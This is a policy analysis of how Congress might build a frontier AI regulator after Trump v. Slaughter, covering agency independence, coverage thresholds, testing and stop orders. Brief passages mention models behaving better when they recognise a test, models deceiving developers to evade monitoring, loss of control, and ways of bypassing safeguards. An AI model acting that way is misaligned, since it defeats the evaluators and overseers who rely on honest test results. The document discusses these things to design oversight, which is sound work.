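For most of the past century, Congress protected regulators by allowing the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's agreement. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court sided with the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) because the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its commissioners did not have to answer to the president as a postmaster did.

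Congress relied on that ruling to create dozens of commissions, including the NRC. The Court began narrowing the ruling in 2010. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises part of it. The FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, imposes penalties in its own hearings and sues companies on behalf of the United States. An AI agency that could write testing standards, fine developers and issue stop orders would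 exercise much the same powers.

On the same day, the Court left in place an order that kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board of governors. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the majority treated the central bank as a special case because of its history, which the majority traced to the early national banks. An AI agency would have no such history, so its designers should not count on the exception.

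Roberts argued that voters can hold a president to account only if the president can control subordinates. He also doubted that independence produces government by neutral experts, since an agency outside the president's control often becomes more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that Congress had good reason to distance subjects such as nuclear energy and chemical hazards from party politics. Harvard law professor Jody Freeman, quoted in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), strongly doubts that the federal energy commission would again resist Trump's efforts to favour coal, as it did in his first term.

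Congress can still make interference slower and more visible. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several methods: requiring Senate confirmation of appointees, setting a quorum, requiring more than a simple majority for some votes, and prescribing procedures the agency must follow before it acts. It adds that these methods may leave an agency slow or unable to act.

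Suppose an AI commission has five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needs four votes for any decision. The president's party cannot lift a stop order without the vote of at least one minority member. But if the president dismisses both minority members, the remaining three cannot issue a stop order either, and developers are free to release their models. A better rule would let a simple majority of sitting members impose a stop order but require four votes to lift one. Existing orders would then stay in force after dismissals until the Senate confirmed new members. Developers would need a right to go to court in the meantime, because a commission without the four votes to lift an order could otherwise block a safe model indefinitely.

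Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. A testing institute would only publish findings, and an ordinary executive agency would issue the stop orders. The Court left open the possibility that leaders of a body with no executive power could keep their protection against dismissal, and the institute might qualify. This is risky, because the dissenters expected even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, to lose its independence. It would be safer for Congress to put the testers in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss that office's head, but for the same reason the office cannot enforce the law.

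### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC had every safeguard that American law then offered, but it lost much of its independence a year before *Slaughter*. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that NRC drafts now become public only after that office agrees to them, and that the president decides if the NRC and the office cannot agree. In May 2025 Trump also ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules wholesale and to decide on reactor designs within 18 months.

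Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whom Trump had first appointed, objected publicly at the agency's annual conference, saying that Congress had built the commission to resist outside pressure as "a purposeful lesson learned from the days of the Atomic Energy Commission", according to The Washington Times (2025). On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed him by email without giving a cause. No president had dismissed an NRC commissioner since the agency opened in 1975. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", as Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reported. Hanson still had statutory protection, but such protection works only if the president respects it or a court quickly reinstates the commissioner.

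The Energy Department, which inherited the promotional side of the old Atomic Energy Commission, also put pressure on the NRC. Energy officials joined a steering group that guides the NRC's reforms. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that one of these officials had said the commission would more or less "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy and Defense departments had already approved. Wright said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the official had only proposed that the agencies do their safety reviews at the same time.

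In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped its own long-standing rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing standards. In July the NRC proposed removing the same principle from its regulations. This does not prove that the Energy Department dictated the proposal, because most commissioners may have agreed with it by then. Part of the problem is that outsiders cannot tell a technical judgement from a political instruction once the White House can choose the commissioners and read the drafts first.

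The administration says excessive regulation has stifled nuclear power for decades. Ho Nieh, who became NRC chair in January 2026, argued that fast-growing demand for electricity requires quicker licensing and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Critics answer that cheap gas and scarce financing held back reactors more than the NRC did. White House review has also delayed some of the work it was meant to speed up. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under review the following February.

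The agency has also lost experienced staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, so the dismissals at the top explain only part of the loss.

Some protections survived. The commission kept its formal powers, two Democrats stayed on it, and a chair could contradict an Energy official in front of senators. NRC staff can also file a written disagreement with a decision, and managers have to reply. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in which two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked for the commissioners' votes and all such disagreements over the reforms, which cover 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. It is still unknown whether the reforms have made reactors less safe, but Congress at least has records to ask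 for. An AI agency could copy the procedure for recording dissent at almost no cost, and *Slaughter* does not prevent it.

### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI has far less protection. No statute sets out its duties or guarantees its independence, it has no commissioners, and the commerce secretary can reorganise it at will. Politicians overruled or bypassed it several times during 2026.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department appointed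 Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Most people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer, and judging a recent employer's models is a legitimate concern. An agency can deal with this conflict of interest by keeping an official out of decisions about that company.

In May, without explanation, the department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the instruction to stop to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who wanted publication to wait until the government had implemented the 2 June executive order and its classified tests. Secrecy has a purpose here, because a detailed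 account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker.

A blanket halt went further than that purpose required. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He wrote that the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

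On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models. Export law allows the department to impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public rule. The law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

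The government said it was worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The dispute was about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. A White House official told Axios that the government had never wanted this outcome but "our hands were tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

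CAISSI was the obvious body to settle a technical disagreement like this. According to Transformer, CAISSI staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the tests apparently had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

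Late in June, after Bessent and Wiles pressed for a settlement, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement altogether, 18 days after imposing it. He said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

The government may have been right about the danger. It can act on intelligence it cannot publish, and a slower procedure might have left a dangerous model available for weeks. But export law controls who receives a technology, so it was a poor tool for fixing a fault in a model that Americans could also misuse. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the faults were serious, whether Anthropic had fixed them, or whether rival models with the same faults had been treated the same way. Anthropic called for a law that would let the government block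 unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

Fall resigned in July, about three months after his appointment, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute became acting director. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to the risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

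A statute would solve some of these problems. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write CAISSI's existing work into law, so that a secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. It would also order a study of moving the centre out of its parent institute. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of Commerce, to the Energy, State or Defense department. Energy has laboratories with long experience of secret work, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Defense knows military risks well, but it buys from developers and has had a quarrel with Anthropic. Moving the centre to another department would bring new conflicts of interest and would not stop a president from replacing the director.

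### A White House body

The Super Intelligence Force gives the people who make the decisions a place to meet, which CAISSI lacked in June. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes technical talks over the Anthropic models that involved Commerce, the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the cyber director and the White House science office. Clashing personalities and poor communication made the dispute worse. A committee that includes these departments and reports to the president could agree on a single position in days, which matters if a model is already doing harm.

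It is the weakest of the four forms for routine regulation. Units that only advise the president generally fall outside the laws that require agencies to publish draft rules, give reasons and release documents. The members have other jobs, and the next president can dissolve the committee on the first day. Its membership also shows how much the meaning of "independent" has changed. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, leads the FTC, whose members *Humphrey's Executor* once protected from being removed by the president without cause.

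The Force is better suited to emergencies and to coordination between departments. A statute could confine it to those tasks by letting only the agency's head issue stop orders, and by requiring any White House instruction about a particular model to be written and sent to the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

### A self-regulatory organisation

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the proposal in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to sell a model in the United States.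 Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop.

FINRA is a private non-profit company, but federal law gives it a great deal of authority. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it. To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which takes public comments and approves or rejects it. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and its hearing panels can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. A broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules or remove its officers for cause.

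A private body of this kind for AI could pay more than the civil service, hire faster and update its technical standards without waiting for Congress, and the president could not simply dismiss its staff. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, few of which could dominate it. An AI body would have about six important members, each with rivals on the same board and enough money to make a threat to leave matter. Nguyen and colleagues warn that industry funding creates conflicts of interest, and would keep industry money out of writing safety standards. They also point out that FINRA has never had to guard findings that were national security secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for foreign spies.

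The Constitution limits how much power a private regulator could hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law in which private boards proposed prices and a public commission approved them. Courts have since asked whether the private body is subordinate to a public one. Federal appeals courts applying that test disagreed about whether the private authority that regulates horse racing can enforce its own rules. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision.

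A stop order can put a developer out of business for weeks, much as an expulsion does a broker, so under that ruling a private AI body might have to wait for its public supervisor to review an order before it took effect. The supervisor would need technical staff who could review the evidence in a day or two, and hiring them would mean building much of a public regulator anyway. After *Slaughter*, the president probably also controls the SEC, or whichever agency supervises the AI body, and could use it to reverse the private body's decisions. If Congress weakened the supervisor to prevent this, courts would be more likely to find that Congress had handed public power to a private company.

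The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the drafting stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Trump's advisers had disagreed about AI oversight since at least June, when the economic adviser Ryan Baasch was pressing for friendlier terms for the industry while Bessent sought a settlement with Anthropic. An order would also have achieved less than its supporters wanted. FINRA's authority rests on a statute that forces brokers to join, and a president cannot impose a similar duty on AI developers without Congress. The order could have set up a voluntary organisation and promised government contracts to its members, but only Congress could make the tests a condition of sale, a step Hassabis left for later. In September the White House settled for the voluntary accord.

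### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute has no more legal independence than CAISSI. In 2025 the minister in charge of it changed its name and priorities without asking Parliament. Yet it appears to have more influence. Transformer notes that the published safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. The institute has far more money and staff, which explains part of the difference. It is also close to the people in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

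So closeness to politicians can help testers when leaders want to hear the results, and the British institute has been lucky to have such leaders so far. But it has not yet had to publish a finding that would wreck a major investment in Britain or a trade deal with Washington. If a minister told it to stay silent, its staff would have no more legal protection than CAISI's had in June.

In the EU, the European Commission, not its AI Office, makes the important decisions, including fines. National governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them as a group. Commissioners promise not to take instructions from any government, but they also manage trade relations with the United States, so a fine on an American developer could easily become part of a larger negotiation. EU privacy law puts more distance between regulators and politics by requiring national data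 protection authorities to act with complete independence.

Two features of the EU system are still worth copying. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so politicians do not make the final decision. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but there is a record of the scientists' warning. An American statute could give an outside panel similar rights and set a deadline for the agency to respond publicly.

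### State regulators as a fallback

Even a president who can dismiss the head of every federal agency has no power to dismiss state officials in California or New York. After *Slaughter*, state regulators are therefore the only regulators independent of the White House, so in deciding whether to override state AI laws, Congress is partly deciding how much to rely on a single federal agency.

The case for overriding state law is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if state rules on training or testing conflicted, it would have to follow the strictest. The strictest state would in effect set the rules for people elsewhere, who have no say over its legislators. States also lack access to classified information about what foreign governments can do with a model. Congress made federal law the only law governing radiation safety at nuclear reactors.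 In 1971 an appeals court stopped Minnesota from imposing stricter limits on radioactive discharges, and the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling the next year. States kept authority over economic matters, however, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste.

The case against an override is that the federal government may block the states and then do little itself, as happened in American banking. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, exempted them from many state laws against abusive lending and did not replace those laws with equally strong rules. The states lost a means of restraining risky mortgages during the boom. The exemption was not the main cause of the financial crisis that followed, because many of the worst loans came from lenders it did not cover. Congress narrowed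 the exemption in 2010.

In June 2026, the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have authorised $100 million for CAISSI and given it a role in licensing private assessors in exchange for suspending state laws for three years. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Baasch was also working within the White House to override state laws. Most Democrats found the draft's override clause too broad, which left the bill almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

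The sponsors then tried to pass the less controversial parts separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISSI's funding only to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. As of early December Congress had not overridden the state laws, and any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced. The delay has left California's rules in force and given New York time to open its new office.

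A future bill could reduce the risk by overriding state laws only on duties that the federal agency already enforces. Those laws would come back into force if the agency lost its quorum, stopped publishing its findings or missed its inspection deadlines. States could also keep the right to receive incident reports and to sue a developer that breaks the federal rules. Developers would have one set of standards to meet, and a president who wanted to stop their enforcement would have to stop state attorneys general as well as the agency.

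## Defining who is covered and what the agency may order

Legislators set a coverage threshold to determine which developers and models fall under the rules, and they list the orders the agency may give. If the threshold leaves out the developer that causes the harm, or the list lets officials do little more than ask questions, the agency can be useless even with a sound mandate and independent leaders. Light duties can apply to many companies, since publishing a safety plan takes a developer little more than staff time. The power to halt a model should apply to only a few companies, and officials need far more information to use it well.

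### Choosing what to measure

The first test for coverage in most frontier AI laws is computing power, measured by the number of operations (individual additions and multiplications) that chips perform while training a model. A developer knows the rough total before training starts because it has to reserve the chips, and an inspector can check the total against the number of chips and the length of the run. But the count doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. It misses gains that come after training, such as those from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and small models trained on a larger model's output.

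Revenue is easier to check, since accountants already audit it, and a revenue test spares start-ups and universities the paperwork. But revenue has little to do with risk, because a company can build a dangerous model years before it sells anything. Spending on AI development is a better guide to what a company can build, although the company has some freedom to decide which costs to label as AI.

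A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger itself. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach, using classified hacking tests. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and developers cannot plan around a secret standard. Hacking tests would also miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a virus that infects people.

A statute can also cover a whole company once it has trained a single model above some threshold. This approach suits risks that are not tied to any one product, such as theft of a model's weights or a developer's use of an unreleased model for its own research. A developer might respond by moving the risky work to a sister company, so whether the statute still covers that work can depend heavily on how it defines an affiliate.

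These measures work best in sequence. The agency can use computing power to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which models need heavier safeguards. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below this threshold because of its abilities or its number of users.

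### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed American text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan as co-lead. Trahan released a revised version in November. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, though he and Trahan are still talking. The revision keeps private verifiers and a government power to block dangerous models. The figures and clauses below come from the July text, and the revision may have changed some of them.

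The lowest tier covers every "frontier developer", meaning any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. A "large" developer must also have taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer must meet both thresholds to fall within either of these tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

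Three invented developers show how the tiers sort companies:

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, which sells a popular assistant | 2 × 10²⁷ operations | $80 billion | $90 billion | Very large |
| Birch, a start-up with business customers | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | $600 million | $2.5 billion | Large |
| Cedar, a research company with no product | 9 × 10²⁶ operations | None | $12 billion | Lowest |

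Every duty in the bill applies to Alder. It must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Birch does not need an IVO, but it must register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and send regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Birch would have lighter duties under California's law, which counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million in a single year.

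Cedar has spent almost five times as much as Birch and trained a bigger model, yet it has fewer duties than either of the others. It does not have to register, publish a framework or hire an auditor. A frontier developer in the lowest tier must publish a report on each model it releases, but Cedar releases none. Cedar would still have to report serious incidents, and the commerce secretary could still order it to stop, but officials would have little information on which to base that decision.

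Companies like Cedar exist. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, reports that Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32 billion and has a website of about 320 words. That company may well have spent much less than Cedar, but investors have shown that they will put very large sums into a laboratory long before it has customers.

Dropping the revenue condition from the top tier would work better than replacing "both" with "either", because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI development is not a small business in need of protection. With "either", a supermarket chain with $5 billion of revenue would join the top tier if it trained one model above the threshold.

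The affiliate rule has a gap too. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting error, because California's law covers both direct and indirect control. But since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what the phrase means, and a developer near the threshold would have a strong reason to sue.

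### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Training gets cheaper, which erodes any fixed threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model able to give expert help with a biological weapon takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, at a cost of $100 million. Better methods halve the number of operations needed every year, and better chips cut the price of each operation by 30 per cent a year. After *t* years:

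*operations needed = 10²⁶ × 0.5^t*

*cost = $100 million × 0.5^t × 0.7^t*

Three years later, training a model with the same ability takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and costs about $4.3 million. The model uses an eighth of the threshold compute, so its developer has no obligations to the agency. The agency can't issue a stop order either, because the FRONTIER Act allows one only against a model above the threshold.

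Cheaper chips also push more developers over the threshold. A full run of 10²⁶ operations now costs about $34 million, so many more companies can afford one, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. The agency then has more developers to supervise and still misses some of the dangerous ones.

The July text lets officials correct only the second problem. It creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who may "increase" the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and must consider doing so at least every two years. The under secretary is supposed to choose levels that cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk, accounting for more efficient training. But nothing in the clause allows the under secretary to lower the thresholds, and a court would be unlikely to interpret "increase" as permission to do so.

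A one-way rule is partly justified because it assures small companies and universities that officials will not extend coverage to them later. A model's ability also becomes less dangerous as defences improve. If many models could find a certain kind of software flaw three years ago, most banks will have fixed it. The second argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines and hospital capacity improve slowly.

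Congress could let the agency lower the threshold if it published its evidence and gave legislators time to object. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ figure, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member governments. The agency could instead designate models one at a time, which would affect fewer companies but would work only if someone brought a small, dangerous model to its attention.

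### Publication, incident reports and testing

The weakest power is to require developers to publish documents such as safety frameworks. Officials need to know very little to use it, since anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website. Researchers, journalists and customers can then hold the developer to what it published. The FRONTIER Act also requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them from knowingly misleading the public in their reports on new models.

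That last duty gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to delay any model that helps a novice make a nerve agent. Under the July text, the developer also picks the risk thresholds in its framework, and the yearly audit checks whether the company followed the framework, not whether the framework was any good. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, though the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this rule-making authority as narrow. An agency can make it harder to comply only on paper by requiring each framework to name the tests, the results that would trigger a delay and the person who decides.

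Incident reports give the agency facts that a developer would rather keep private. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four require no harm, so the agency would hear about near misses. To use the reports, officials must know enough about normal operations to recognise a pattern across several companies.

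A developer can easily avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A company with poor logs will therefore have few incidents to report. The agency needs a rule about what developers must record, and it should treat a company's failure to report any incidents as a reason to inspect.

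Unreleased models are another gap. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for federal law, would require reports of incidents "involving deployed models". In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), consumer groups and AI safety organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about loss of control incidents with unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act makes developers state whether an incident involved internal use. This is the better rule, because a developer can lose control of a model it has not released.

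The next power is access for testing. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISSI (still called CAISI in June) to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once the centre has the staff to do it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, covering developers above a computing threshold. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

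Tests can easily give misleading results. A developer might submit the model without the web browser and coding tools that customers will give it, or keep training it after the test is over. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. So the agency has to know which version the developer will run, and with which tools and safeguards. It can ask for a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. It should also test the model with the safeguards switched off, because attackers will try to remove them.

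### Required corrections and pre-release approval

Testing accomplishes little if the developer can ignore the results. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's role is to "recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". Developers would publish the findings and explain how they responded. That may be enough when a fault is embarrassing and easy to fix, but it is less likely to work when fixing it would take two months and a rival is about to launch. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, notes that OpenAI published it in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company is entitled to propose its own regulation, but legislators should expect it to leave out the powers it would find most burdensome.

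To require a correction, officials must understand the fault well enough to tell whether a repair works. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, they rely on the verifier for this. The verifier recommends corrective actions, and the developer has 14 days to describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take". The verifier then gives an opinion on whether those actions are adequate, and the developer sends everything to the under secretary.

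A developer could go through all these steps without repairing anything. The bill penalises failing to file the response, but no clause makes it an offence to leave a promised repair undone. The under secretary is supposed to write rules on when a correction becomes mandatory, but the list of offences does not include breaking them. Making it an offence to miss an agreed repair date would close this gap. The testers should also retest with new requests, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests used in the first test while it still answers close variants.

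The verifier's test is also odd. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass even if a further $100 million safeguard could halve the chance of disaster, saving an expected $5 billion, because the test compares only total benefits and total risk. A better test would also require any safeguard whose expected saving clearly exceeds its cost.

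The September letter to the Senate raises a more basic objection, that government rather than companies should set mandatory safety standards. Hashim and colleagues, whose newsletter favours strong rules, say the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards. One serious argument for waiting is that nobody yet has a test that reliably shows a model to be safe, and a premature standard could push every developer towards whatever the test measures. But without a standard, two verifiers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer will prefer the lenient one.

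Pre-release approval keeps a model off the market until the agency consents. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create this kind of licence. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although participation under the June order is officially voluntary. To approve models, an agency must know what counts as safe enough and judge every model on time, including the many harmless ones. Other powers let officials concentrate on the cases that worry them.

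Companies will test the limits of any approval rule. They might describe a major new model as an update to an approved one, or share it with thousands of "testing partners" before asking for consent. The FRONTIER Act does not require approval, but it shows the risk because its definitions do not count giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation as deployment. A licensing statute would need to limit the number of such testers. It would also need to address internal use, since a developer waiting for approval can still use the model in its own research. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

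### Stop orders

A stop order lets the agency act against a model that is already in use. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could also restrict it only for certain customers, or until the developer adds a particular safeguard, so "kill switch" is a slightly misleading name.

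The secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill defines an imminent risk as "present or impending".

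Those words could give the secretary two very different powers. On a broad reading, a model that could help terrorists poses a present risk from the day it exists, so the secretary may act at once. On a narrow reading, the harm itself must be close, which would rule out most orders until it was too late. Congress should choose, for example by allowing an order if the harm could plausibly happen before an ordinary rule or court case would prevent it.

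Suppose the secretary serves an order on a developer on 1 March:

1. The first order is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The hearing officer works for the secretary, but the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
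3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, or a week after the hearing decision if that is earlier. The secretary must issue a final order before then or let the developer resume.
4. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, until 14 July if the secretary issues it on 15 April, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on a new finding. There is no limit on the number of renewals.
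5. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order normally stays in force meanwhile. The judge may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the losing side can appeal.

The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Every order must include the conditions that would end it. These are considerable improvements on the export letter that stopped Anthropic's two best models in June.

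However, a judge cannot review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order follows. If none does, a judge can never review it, except on a constitutional claim. The June restriction lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a secretary could shut down a model for that long for a bad reason, then withdraw the order without ever having to defend the evidence in court. The secretary must send each order to congressional committees within three days and cannot repeat a provisional order on the same facts, which limits the abuse. Allowing a judge to review the evidence after, say, two weeks would limit it further without forcing the government to argue its case at the start of an emergency.

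The secretary can avoid the technical safeguard by not publishing methods for judging such risks. If the secretary has published them, the department must apply them to the model and attach the results before a final order. The secretary must also consult the under secretary for AI security, the most technical person in the process, but can overrule this official. An AI statute could instead require the agency to publish its methods by a fixed date, and let the secretary act only provisionally without them.

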